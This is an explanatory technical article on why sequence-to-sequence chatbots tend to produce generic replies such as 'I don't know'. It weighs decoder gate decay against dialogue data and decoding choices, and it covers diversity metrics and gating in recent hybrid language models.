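# Why sequence-to-sequence chatbots give generic replies, and the designs that feed the conversation to every decoding step

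## How an encoder-decoder chatbot writes a reply, and what a generic reply is

A sequence-to-sequence chatbot answers a typed message by composing a sentence one word at a time, using patterns learned from a large body of human conversation. Older chatbots either matched the user's words against hand-written templates, as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) and its many successors did, or retrieved the best-fitting answer from a stored collection. Around 2015, neural networks that generate their own text became the focus of much of the research (Csáky, 2019, *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*).

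The encoder-decoder model, also called the sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, came from machine translation. It joins two networks, an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output text. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used such a pair to score candidate translations of English phrases into French. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one to produce whole translations. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, then trained the same kind of network on helpdesk chats and film subtitles, treating each line as the source sentence and the next line as its translation. Chatbots of this type wrote fluent sentences, but they gave the same safe reply to many different messages, very often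 "I don't know". Researchers have disagreed about how far this is caused by the way the decoder receives the conversation and how far by the way the program picks its words.

### From the message to the context vector

In one of Vinyals and Le's test exchanges, a person typed "how are you?" and the program replied "i'm good." The program first splits the message into tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks ("how", "are", "you", "?"), and adds a marker for the end of the message. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of perhaps 300 or 1,000 numbers. Training adjusts these lists so that words with similar uses end up with similar numbers.

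The encoder is a recurrent neural network. It takes in the embeddings one at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, which it revises after each token. In the simplest kind of recurrent network the revision is

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

where x_t is the embedding of the current token, h_(t−1) is the state before that token, W and U are grids of learned weights, and f is a function that holds every number within a fixed range. After "how" the state depends on one word. After "are" it depends on two words and their order, and after the end marker it depends on the whole message. This last state is the context vector, which Vinyals and Le call the thought vector. It has the same length for a greeting as for a paragraph (8,000 numbers in the translation model of Sutskever and colleagues). A chatbot that takes earlier turns into account can simply join them to the new message and encode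 the lot, so "context" here means the message together with whatever part of the conversation goes in with it.

### From the context vector to the reply

The decoder is a second recurrent network with its own weights. In Sutskever and colleagues' version, the context vector is the decoder's starting state, and a marker is its first input. The decoder uses its state to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary, which held 100,000 words in Vinyals and Le's subtitle model. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the example, the first output is "i". The program feeds "i" back in as the next input, the state changes, and a new set of probabilities yields "'m". The same steps produce "good", the full stop and then the end marker, which stops the process.

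The probability of the complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the context, y is the reply, y_t is its t-th word, and y_<t is the prefix, the words written before y_t. In the example, the product starts with the probability of "i" given the message, times the probability of "'m" given the message and "i", and continues to the end marker. The formula is an ordinary rule of probability and holds for any way of writing sentences from left to right. The network estimates each factor. Every factor includes x, but the decoder of Sutskever and colleagues receives the context vector only once, at the start, which is called initial-state conditioning. The decoder of Cho and colleagues receives the vector again at each word, which is called every-step conditioning.

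### Gates

A simple recurrent network is hard to train when a word depends on something many steps back, so nearly all of these chatbots used one of two more elaborate kinds. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list of numbers called the cell state, c, and updates it as follows:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

The term g_t is new content, which the network computes from the current word and its previous output. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the dots mean entry-by-entry multiplication. Where the forget gate is 1, the stored number stays the same. At 0.5 it is halved, and at 0 it becomes 0. The input gate sets how much new content is added, and an output gate sets how much of the cell state is used to predict the next word. The network recomputes all three gates at every step from the same two inputs as g_t.

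The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a lighter design that Cho and colleagues introduced. It has no separate cell state:

h_t = z_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t

The update gate z_t sets the share of the old state that is kept, and the rest of the new state comes from the candidate h̃_t. A reset gate controls how much the old state contributes to that candidate. Some accounts, including Scotti, Sbattella and Tedesco's *A Primer on Seq2Seq Models for Generative Chatbots*, swap z_t and 1 − z_t, so a high update gate keeps most of the old state in some papers and replaces most of it in others. In either network, by the time the decoder chooses "good" in "i'm good", the gates have already acted three times on the starting state that held the message.

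### Training and the choice of words

Likelihood training adjusts the weights of both networks to raise the probability of the replies in the training data. It maximises the average of log p(y | x) over all pairs of context x and reply y. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per word. A word given probability p adds a penalty of −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred.

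During training, the decoder receives the preceding words of the true reply at each step, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the person in the data answered "not bad", but the half-trained network gives "i" the highest probability as the first word. The program still feeds in "not" at the next step and penalises the network according to the probability it then gives "bad". In use there is no true reply, so the program feeds the decoder its own earlier choices.

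Vinyals and Le's larger training set held 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitles do not identify the speakers, so some "replies" are the same character continuing to speak. The trained network reached a perplexity of 17 on subtitles outside the training set, compared with 28 for a model that counts short runs of words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a value of 17 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 17 equally likely words. Perplexity does not directly measure the sentences a program outputs, because those also depend on how the program uses the probabilities to search for a reply.

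Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, but this can miss the most probable reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the decoder gives "i" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "fine" 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "i". If "'m" then has probability 0.8 and "good" 0.5, the reply "i'm good." has a probability of at most 0.2. The reply "fine." would have a probability of about 0.36 if the full stop had probability 0.9 and the end marker were nearly certain.

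Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial replies at once. At each step it extends every one of them with every word in the vocabulary, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps only the best B. When a partial reply gains the end marker, the program moves it from the beam to a list of finished replies, and it eventually outputs the one with the highest score. In the invented example, a search with B = 2 would keep "fine" and find the reply with the higher total probability. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit in translation with a beam of two. Dialogue researchers have used beams of 20 and even 200.

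Both methods approximate the most probable reply, and beam search comes closer to it. A program can also sample, drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability.

### Replies from the first systems

Vinyals and Le's subtitle model answered some questions well. It said that a cat has four legs and that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good." Asked the purpose of emotions, it answered "i don't know". In a longer exchange about morality, it replied "i don't know what ethics is", "i don't know how to tell you" and then "i don't know" again. Vinyals and Le conceded that the model gives "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers". They chose these samples to illustrate the model's abilities, so the samples cannot show how often it gave such generic replies. Human judges still preferred it to CleverBot, a popular chatbot of the older kind, on 97 of 200 questions, and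 preferred CleverBot on 60.

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) gave the first detailed discussion of the problem a month later, in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*. Their model had an extra recurrent network that read the conversation utterance by utterance, and they trained it on three-turn exchanges from film scripts. With beam search, some replies fitted well. For example, the model answered "well, I guess I'll be going now" with "I'll see you tomorrow." But most were generic, "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", and a plainer recurrent network behaved the same way. When they sampled from the model instead of using beam search, the problem did not occur, and the replies contained many topic-specific words. People give generic replies too, and a single one is rarely a mistake. In two of the four exchanges printed in the paper, the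 line in the film script was "yeah." or "oh."

In October 2015, Li, Galley and colleagues reported in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that four stock replies made up 32 percent of all the replies from their subtitle model: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", and a sentence doubting that something was a good idea. In a random sample of ten messages, the model gave "I don't know what you are talking about" in reply to three quite different ones, including "I'm losing my grip." Simple messages such as "How are you doing?" tended to get reasonable answers, but the replies grew duller as the messages grew more complex.

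Li and colleagues also listed the candidate replies that beam search had ranked. The scores are average log probabilities, so a score nearer zero means a more probable reply. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" scored −0.79, "I'm fine" scored −1.06, and "Twenty-five" came much further down the list at −1.64. The model rated several replies that didn't answer the question as more probable than one that did.

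### Four faults that are easy to confuse

A generic reply is one that would fit almost any message. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot that replies "That sounds like a lot of fun!" when its partner mentions studying law. The reply makes sense, but it would make as much sense after news of a holiday or a new job.

Being short is different from being generic. "Twenty-five" is one word and answers the question exactly, while "I don't know what you are talking about" is eight words long and generic. Replies often have both faults, and descriptions tend to merge them. Ludwig (2017), for example, writes of "short responses with high prior probability, regardless of the input" in *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents*. A reply's prior probability is its probability before considering the context, in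 effect its average probability over all the messages a chatbot might receive.

See and colleagues use "repetition" to mean that a chatbot repeats its own earlier utterances, repeats itself within one utterance, or echoes its partner. The repeated words may be rare and specific. An irrelevant reply has no connection with the message, but it can still be specific. When Vinyals and Le asked CleverBot whether the sky is blue or black, it answered "I am 200 years old." A reply can have more than one of these faults, as "I'm fine" does in answer to a question about age.

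Much of the literature, including *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018), describes the problem of generic replies as low diversity. Diversity is a property of a set of replies, so a chatbot that answered every message with "The Pacific Ocean" would have almost no diversity, even though the reply itself is specific. Most automatic metrics intended to measure genericness actually measure diversity.

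### What the common measures capture

Average reply length is the crudest of these measures. It reflects how short the replies are but can't be used to detect long generic ones, and a developer can raise it without changing the network by adding a length bonus to the beam search score.

The usual measure is distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced. Distinct-1 is the number of different words across all the replies, divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. Ten replies of "I don't know" contain 30 words, three of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.1. On Twitter conversations, Li and colleagues' standard model scored 0.023 on distinct-1 with a beam of 200 and 0.032 with greedy decoding, so the more thorough search for the most probable reply produced less varied text.

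Distinct-n ignores the message, and a stream of random words would score very well. Li and colleagues' results show that more varied replies are not always better. An older system based on phrase translation scored 0.098, nearly twice the 0.051 of their best modified seq2seq model, but human judges preferred the modified model's replies.

Length distorts the measure as well. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies, but the division overcorrects. As a text grows, its total word count rises steadily, while new words turn up more and more rarely. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words and found that the score fell sharply with length, although the variety of the source had not changed. Their correction replaces the total C with the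 number of different words one would expect in C random draws from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

where N is the number of different words. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with human ratings of diversity for ten dialogue methods. On everyday conversations the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and on film subtitles from 0.62 to 0.65. Ten methods make a small sample, and Liu and colleagues dropped raters who agreed too little with the average, which flatters any measure that tracks the average. The bias itself is a matter of arithmetic. It means that one cannot safely compare distinct-n scores between models whose replies differ much in length, or between test sets of different sizes.

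Word entropy measures how evenly a chatbot uses different words. It equals −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the chatbot's replies. A program that always outputs "I don't know" has an entropy of about 1.6 bits whether it answers ten messages or ten thousand, while its distinct-1 score falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. Entropy also falls when a chatbot relies heavily on a few words. Distinct-1 doesn't reflect this imbalance, because it counts each different word once, however often it recurs. Neither entropy nor distinct-n takes account of the message being answered. Jiang and de Rijke discuss a different entropy, calculated from the decoder's probabilities for a single next word, which indicates how confident the network is at that step.

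Some researchers score the rarity of words instead, reasoning that generic replies consist of common words. See and colleagues used such a score to steer their chatbot. A moderate push towards rare words gave usable replies, but the strongest push they show gave a nonsensical reply that began "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino". Unlike rarity scores, word-overlap scores such as BLEU take the conversation into account, because they count the words and phrases a reply shares with the one a person gave. Serban and colleagues chose not to use them because a generic reply can match the person's reply on punctuation and pronouns while sharing none of its content.

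Only human judges assess directly whether a reply suits its message. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) popularized two yes-or-no labels for this, and *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) defines them. A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and contradicts nothing that came earlier, and it is specific if it is particular to the given context. The labels are separate because a reply can be sensible without being specific. For example, GenericBot, a test program in the 2020 paper, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", which often makes sense but isn't specific to any context.

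Human labels cost money, and they depend on the instructions given to the judges. Li and colleagues told their judges to prefer the more specific of two replies, so the results measure which system was more specific, not which one people would rather talk to. Judges who label single replies can also miss repetition across a conversation, since they may reasonably accept one "I don't know".

Ludwig attributes generic replies to the architecture, because the decoder receives the context only as its starting state and its gates can then erase that information as the reply proceeds. Li and colleagues instead attribute them to the data and the objective. Generic replies are far more frequent in recorded dialogue than any one specific reply, so a program that learns by likelihood and outputs the most probable reply will favour them.

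## How the decoder's gates can erase the user's message

Ludwig's argument starts from the way a decoder's states nest inside one another. Let v be the context vector, and let F stand for everything the decoder does to its state in one step. With initial-state conditioning, the states are

h_0 = v

h_1 = F(v, y_0)

h_2 = F(F(v, y_0), y_1)

h_3 = F(F(F(v, y_0), y_1), y_2)

where y_0 is the marker that starts the reply, and y_1 and y_2 are the first two words of the reply. The context vector appears only in the innermost bracket, so the message affects the tenth word only after ten rounds of F. Because the forget gate can shrink the stored numbers in every round, a footnote in Ludwig's paper warns that the influence of the context "may decrease exponentially" as the reply goes on.

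Li and colleagues had described a similar fading in 2015, but they attributed it to the state having to take in each new word of the reply, which weakens the message's influence. They added in a footnote that attention might help. Both effects appear in the LSTM's equations.

### How much of the starting state survives

Substituting each step of the LSTM's update, c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t, into the next gives

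c_1 = f_1 · c_0 + i_1 · g_1

c_2 = f_2 · f_1 · c_0 + f_2 · i_1 · g_1 + i_2 · g_2

and after t steps

c_t = (f_1 · f_2 · … · f_t) · c_0 + Σ_j (i_j · f_(j+1) · … · f_t) · g_j

where j runs from 1 to t. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unrolled the LSTM in this way to show that the cell state is a weighted sum of everything the network has written into it. The weight of each item is the input gate at the moment of writing, multiplied by every forget gate since then, so it can only fall. In a decoder, c_0 comes from the message, and the surviving share of c_0 is the product of all the forget gates so far.

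If the forget gate had the same value at every step, the starting content would shrink as follows:

| Forget gate | Left after 5 words | Left after 20 words | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 99.5 |

The timescale in the last column, −1/ln f, is the number of steps after which about 37 percent is left. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) used it in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* to describe how long each cell of a trained network remembers. When f is close to 1, a small increase in f makes the timescale much longer. A gate of 0.99 gives a memory about ten times as long as a gate of 0.9.

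The GRU has an equivalent formula, with the update gate z in place of the forget gate:

h_t = (z_1 · z_2 · … · z_t) · h_0 + Σ_j ((1 − z_j) · z_(j+1) · … · z_t) · h̃_j

The percentages in the table also apply to the GRU. The weights in this sum always add up to 1, so the GRU's state is a weighted average of the starting state and the later candidates. With an update gate of 0.9, the state after five words is 59 percent starting state and 41 percent later candidates.

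An LSTM has separate forget and input gates, so it does not have to trade old content for new in this way. If both gates stay near 1, the starting content survives almost whole, but after twenty words it shares the cell with twenty later additions. Li and colleagues described this fading, in which the message is still there but newer material outweighs it. The product of the forget gates doesn't capture this effect, and in some cases it overstates the damage. If a cell still holds 12 percent of its starting value and almost nothing else, the layers above can make up for the shrinkage with larger weights. In practice, information is lost when the remainder is small compared with what else the network has written into the cell.

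### What trained gates do

In a real decoder, each cell has its own gate value, which can change from step to step. A decoder with 1,000 cells could clear 900 of them at every step and still hold the message in the other 100.

Gates also lengthen a network's memory. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a sentence through an LSTM and a simple recurrent network of the same width without gates. The simple network's stored numbers changed much more at each word. They suggest that the LSTM's "lazy behavior" may help explain its longer memory. They compared the networks by eye on a single sentence, so the result only illustrates the point.

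Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied the gates more systematically. They trained LSTMs to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code one character at a time, and counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and none stayed below 0.1. This doesn't prove long memory, because a forget gate of exactly 0.9 leaves only 12 percent of a cell's content after twenty steps. A cell that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks for about 230 characters is better evidence. To keep even half its content that long by the forget gate alone, it would need an average gate value of about 0.997.

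Most cells in a word-level network forget much faster. Mahto and colleagues measured the average forget gates of an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with about 930,000 training words. More than 90 percent of the cells had timescales under 10 steps, which corresponds to an average gate value below about 0.905. The longest timescales were around 150 steps, enough to keep 88 percent of a cell's content over a twenty-word reply. Most cells therefore forgot fast enough for Ludwig's argument, but a minority hardly forgot. These gates are only a rough guide to those of a chatbot, because the network was predicting running text and wasn't given a user's message.

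Mahto and colleagues also trained the same network on an artificial version of the text in which each word depended only on the word before it. Earlier words were useless for prediction, and the gates adapted to this. The timescales settled at around half a step, equivalent to an average gate of about 0.14. This is a serious difficulty for Ludwig's argument, because a chatbot's gates may also discard the message as a result of adapting to the training data. If the replies in that data depend only loosely on the messages before them, likelihood training does little to make the network retain those messages. The gates would then erase the message, but the data would be the cause of the generic replies.

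Another experiment by Mahto and colleagues gives the argument some support. They fixed the gates of part of the network in advance so that more cells had long timescales. Perplexity fell slightly, from 61.4 to 59.7, so ordinary training had made the network forget somewhat more than was best for predicting this text. The gain came from rare words. Perplexity on words that appear fewer than 100 times in the training text fell from about 2,250 to 2,100, but it did not improve on the most common words. Switching off the cells with timescales of 20 to 300 steps also harmed predictions of rare words most. Generic replies consist mostly of common words, while the words that make a reply specific, such as the name of a town or an illness, tend to be rare. A decoder whose long-memory cells have lost the message should therefore do worst on those specific words.

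### Indirect routes for the message

The product of the forget gates measures only how much of the starting state is carried forward directly. Information from the message can also reach later states through the new content, which depends partly on the network's previous output. At the first step that output comes from the message, so the new content g_1 can be a rewritten version of the message, which the input gate stores while the forget gate clears the original. Applying F repeatedly does not by itself destroy information, since an F that copied the state perfectly could be applied a hundred times without loss.

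Levy and colleagues tested how much LSTMs depend on this kind of rewriting. When they made the network's new content depend only on the current word, the medium-sized model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank improved from 83.9 to 80.5. Removing the gates and keeping the rewriting raised it to 140.9. The gated sum therefore accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, which supports Ludwig's focus on the gates. In another version, the gates also depended only on the current input, so within each layer the starting state could act only through the product of the forget gates. The medium model still scored 83.3, but a larger one worsened from 78.8 to 82.9, so the state's indirect influence through the gates and new content was of some use there. These were all language models, and a decoder that has to preserve a message might rely more on rewriting.

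The reply's earlier words give the user's message a second indirect route to later decoding steps. Suppose a user writes "I missed my train to Lisbon" and the reply begins "Lisbon is". The program feeds both words back into the decoder, so the topic is present again even if the gates have erased it. A generic opening such as "I don't" contains nothing about trains or Lisbon, so feeding it back does little to make the rest of the reply specific.

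### The first words of a reply

Erasure would explain a reply that begins well and then drifts better than one that is generic from the start. Generic replies are often short, so the message has little time to fade. The decoder chooses the three words of "I don't know" after one, two and three gate updates. With a forget gate of 0.9, it still has 90, 81 and 73 percent of the starting content when it chooses them. Even with a gate of 0.5, it has half when it chooses "I". The decoder therefore has more of the message at the first word than at later ones. Li and colleagues argue that the first words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so one of their modified scoring rules penalises predictable words only near the start of the reply.

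Fading late in a reply can still affect which reply the program outputs, because beam search compares sequences of several words. "I don't know" and "I left it on the train to Lisbon" both begin with "I". In the longer reply, "Lisbon" is the eighth word. By then, a gate of 0.9 has left 43 percent of the starting content, and a gate of 0.5 has left 0.4 percent. If the decoder's state no longer indicates which city the user mentioned, the decoder will divide its probability among many cities. The low probability of "Lisbon" then lowers the specific reply's total score, while the generic reply ends before the fading matters.

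This answer cannot explain all the evidence. Li and colleagues' greedy decoder, which chooses the first word without comparing later ones, produced replies only a little more varied than those from beam search. Their ranking of replies to "How old are you?" is even harder to explain by slow erasure over many steps. A one-word answer such as "Twenty-five" came well below the longer "I don't know", although the decoder chooses a one-word answer when the least of the message has been erased.

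### What the argument predicts

If the gates erase the message, its influence on the decoder should fall with each word. One test is to give a trained decoder the same prefix after different messages and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next word. The prefix must be the same because the words already written also carry information about the message. The difference should be large at the first word and shrink as the prefix gets longer.

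A decline in the message's influence over the course of a reply would not prove that the gates were at fault. In human conversation, too, the later words of a sentence often depend more on the words just before them than on what the other person said. After "I left it on the", a noun is likely whatever the question was. Even a perfect model of dialogue would therefore show some decline, so blaming the gates requires evidence of a steeper one.

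The gate explanation also predicts that a decoder will give fewer generic replies if it receives the context again at every word. This is a better test because the rival explanation predicts little change. If the training data make "I don't know" the most probable reply, a decoder will still produce it even with full access to the message. The comparison is only fair if both decoders have the same training data, a similar size and the same method of choosing words. Ludwig reports that short, generic replies do not occur in a model that supplies the context vector at each step, and says this is probably due to the architecture, but does not run this comparison.

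### Gated recurrence in current language models

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence. For each token, an attention layer looks up stored entries for all earlier tokens, so longer conversations need more memory and computation. Many recent models therefore replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, whose state stays the same size regardless of the text's length. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among the openly available hybrids.

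The recurrent layers use gates much like those of an LSTM. In Mamba, one of the best-known designs, the update is

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t · x_t

where a_t plays the part of the forget gate and lies between 0 and 1. Mamba computes both a_t and b_t from the current token's representation. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen models use, stores a table of associations in a matrix S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

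The last term stores a value v_t under a key k_t. The bracket first removes some or all of what the table already holds under that key, and α_t, again between 0 and 1, scales down the whole table. These models have no separate encoder, so the user's message starts to fade from a recurrent layer's state as soon as the model has read it.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that in a single layer of Mamba and many related designs, a token's influence on later outputs falls at least exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the largest decay factor. They measured influence by how much a small change to the token alters the later output. Mamba models of several sizes showed this decline before training and throughout it, so the data cannot be its only cause. When a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model had to find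 a statement hidden in a long document, it did worse the nearer the statement was to the beginning, while a transformer did equally well at every position. Fixing one of Mamba's decay factors at 1 and another at 0, so that one part of the state never fades and another keeps nothing, improved recall of distant tokens.

The size of the state also limits how much it can hold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that each of a Gated DeltaNet layer's parallel units, or heads, can hold about 128 associations. A long enough document would exceed that even without decay. A one-line chat message probably would not, so this limit matters less for the older chatbots than for models that read whole documents.

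Limited size and decay do not explain every failure. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba models a name to look up and then a telephone directory, so the models needed to remember only one number. Accuracy still fell as the directory grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long directories. They then copied the gate values for that entry's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one, and accuracy rose almost to the marked level. Without the marker, a token's representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that it belonged to the right entry, and the gates took several more layers to reflect this. By then, the number had already passed through many of the layers that should have stored it. The gates did decide what the model remembered, as Ludwig's argument supposes, but they failed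 because they lacked the information to recognise what was important.

In hybrid models, the recurrent state and the attention store hold different information. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids read a context, then deleted one of the two memories before asking a question. With only the attention store, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at recalling particular items. With only the recurrent state, they got none right, even from short lists. But the recurrent state preserved the manner of the reply. After the instruction "Answer only in French", a model with only the recurrent state answered a greeting with "Bonjour!", while one with only the attention store answered "Hello!", although it could still name French as the requested language.

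A state that keeps a conversation's tone but none of its particulars is roughly what one would expect behind a generic reply. The comparison is limited because these recurrent layers were trained alongside attention and could leave exact recall to it, whereas purely recurrent models retain at least some recall. Because deleting half of a model's memory is also an unnatural test, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer took its facts from the attention store and its language from the recurrent state.

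Designers keep some attention layers mainly for this exact recall. The Qwen team uses one in every four layers, and explains in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that a fixed-size memory cannot exactly reproduce direct retrieval of earlier tokens. In their comparison of three models, the mixture of Gated DeltaNet and full attention averaged 53.8 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 percent for full attention alone, so recurrent layers can improve a model as well as reduce the computation it needs. But the attention must reach the whole text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) proves that a hybrid whose attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens does not regain strong recall.

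In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, some purely recurrent and others with between three and 24 recurrent layers per attention layer. As the share of attention rose, recall improved markedly, while performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. They recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer. They also warn against choosing the ratio by training loss, which mostly reflects the prediction of short texts and can be low even when a model fails to retain details from its input.

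## Why dialogue data make the most probable reply a generic one

Even if its gates work perfectly and keep every detail of the user's message, a decoder will answer "I don't know" whenever that is the most probable reply. According to the rival explanation, dialogue data often make it the most probable reply.

### One message, many good replies

People answering the same question may say entirely different things, whereas people translating the same sentence aim for the same meaning even if they choose different words. *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "What are you going to do?", for which "having lunch", "watching movies" and "sleeping" are all good answers. More context narrows the choice but rarely leaves only one good answer.

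Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, call this a one-to-many problem. For each test context from a collection of telephone conversations, they retrieved ten candidate replies from other conversations on the same topic. A classifier trained on two experts' judgements accepted an average of 6.7 of the ten as valid. The valid replies to one context also did about four different things, such as asking a question or agreeing. The true number of valid replies must be far higher, since only ten candidates were retrieved per context.

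Conversely, "yes", "no" and "I don't know" can each follow a huge range of messages. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, looked for both patterns in DailyDialog, a collection of 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations. Of its 72,000 different messages, 60,000 appear with only one reply, so the data seldom contain several answers to exactly the same message. A network can still learn that many answers are possible, because similar messages get similar context vectors. For example, one person in the data answers "What did you do today?" and another answers "So what did you do today?", and the network treats the two questions as nearly the same.

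### Why a perfect model would still output "I don't know"

Suppose someone asks 1,000 people what they are doing this evening. Thirty say "I don't know", and the other 970 each give a different, specific answer. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.03 and each of the other replies 0.001. A program that outputs the most probable reply will therefore always choose "I don't know", although 97 percent of the people said something specific.

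The generic reply in this example comes from choosing the single most probable sentence, not from an error in the model. If the program drew replies from the model at random, 97 in 100 would be specific.

The program compares exact sentences, so replies that agree in substance still count separately. Perhaps 200 of the 970 are about plans to watch a film, but they name different films and use different wording, so each has a probability of only 0.001. Answers to "How old are you?" are likewise divided among dozens of ages and several ways of stating them. This may be why "Twenty-five" came so far down Li and colleagues' list, a result that gradual erasure could not explain.

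Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how rare an output can be and still be the most probable. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the usual name for choosing the most probable output.) In their example, a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has ε/10, so a good translation is the most probable as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper, though, might have 2^100 possible abstracts. Ten bad outputs would then have to make up less than about 8 × 10^−30 of the data, or one of them would be the most probable abstract. "I don't know" is a legitimate reply and not an error in the data, but the same arithmetic applies, so the more good replies a message has, the smaller the share of the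 data a stock reply needs to be the most probable.

Greedy decoding doesn't compare whole replies, so the example doesn't apply to it directly. If 400 of the 1,000 answers began with "I'm", a greedy program would start with "I'm" and might finish with something specific. But it still picks the most common next word at each step, and a common opening followed by its most common continuation is often a stock phrase.

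### The model and the method of choosing

On this account, a trained model should match its data fairly well, and searching for the most probable output should spoil the match. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found this pattern in translation when they compared human translations with random samples from trained models and with beam search output. The samples were close to the human translations in length and, in most cases, in word use. Beam search usually produced shorter translations and strayed further from the word patterns of the training data. Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. The total averaged between 16 and 58 percent, depending on the languages. Because the probability is spread so thinly, the most probable translation is a poor guide to what the model has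 learned.

Serban and colleagues had seen something similar in dialogue, where one trained network gave generic replies under beam search and topic-specific ones under sampling. The sampled replies show that the network has not reduced all conversation to "I don't know", but they don't show whether it uses the message. A network that had lost the message completely would also produce varied sentences full of specific words when sampled, only on the wrong topics.

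Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same kind of transformer to translate and to correct grammar. Most sentences have many good translations, but an ungrammatical sentence has few good corrections. Translation quality peaked with a beam of four and fell steeply as the beam grew. Grammar correction levelled off at a beam of about ten and did not get worse with larger beams. On average, the grammar model gave 40 percent of its probability to a single correction, so it made sense to search for the most probable output.

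In larger models, too, the most probable reply depends on the question. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search, which is certain to find the most probable output, on LLaMA-7B, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. For 71 percent of 1,000 prompts, the most probable output was no text at all. The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 8 percent for Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and answers. LLaMA's non-empty outputs came mostly from prompts that asked for a single fact, and the prompts that led to empty outputs from Alpaca and Guanaco were generally open-ended. An empty reply is about as generic as a reply can be, and these models could attend to every word of the prompt at every decoding step.

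### Translation with shuffled sentences

Wei and colleagues tried to make a translation system produce dull output by changing only its training data. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled the German side of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of them, so that each English sentence in the shuffled pairs came with a random German one. Although each English sentence still had only one partner, a network trained on many such pairs learns that almost any German sentence may follow, much as many replies may follow a message. For comparison, they trained a chatbot of the same design on 221,000 pairs of lines from film scripts.

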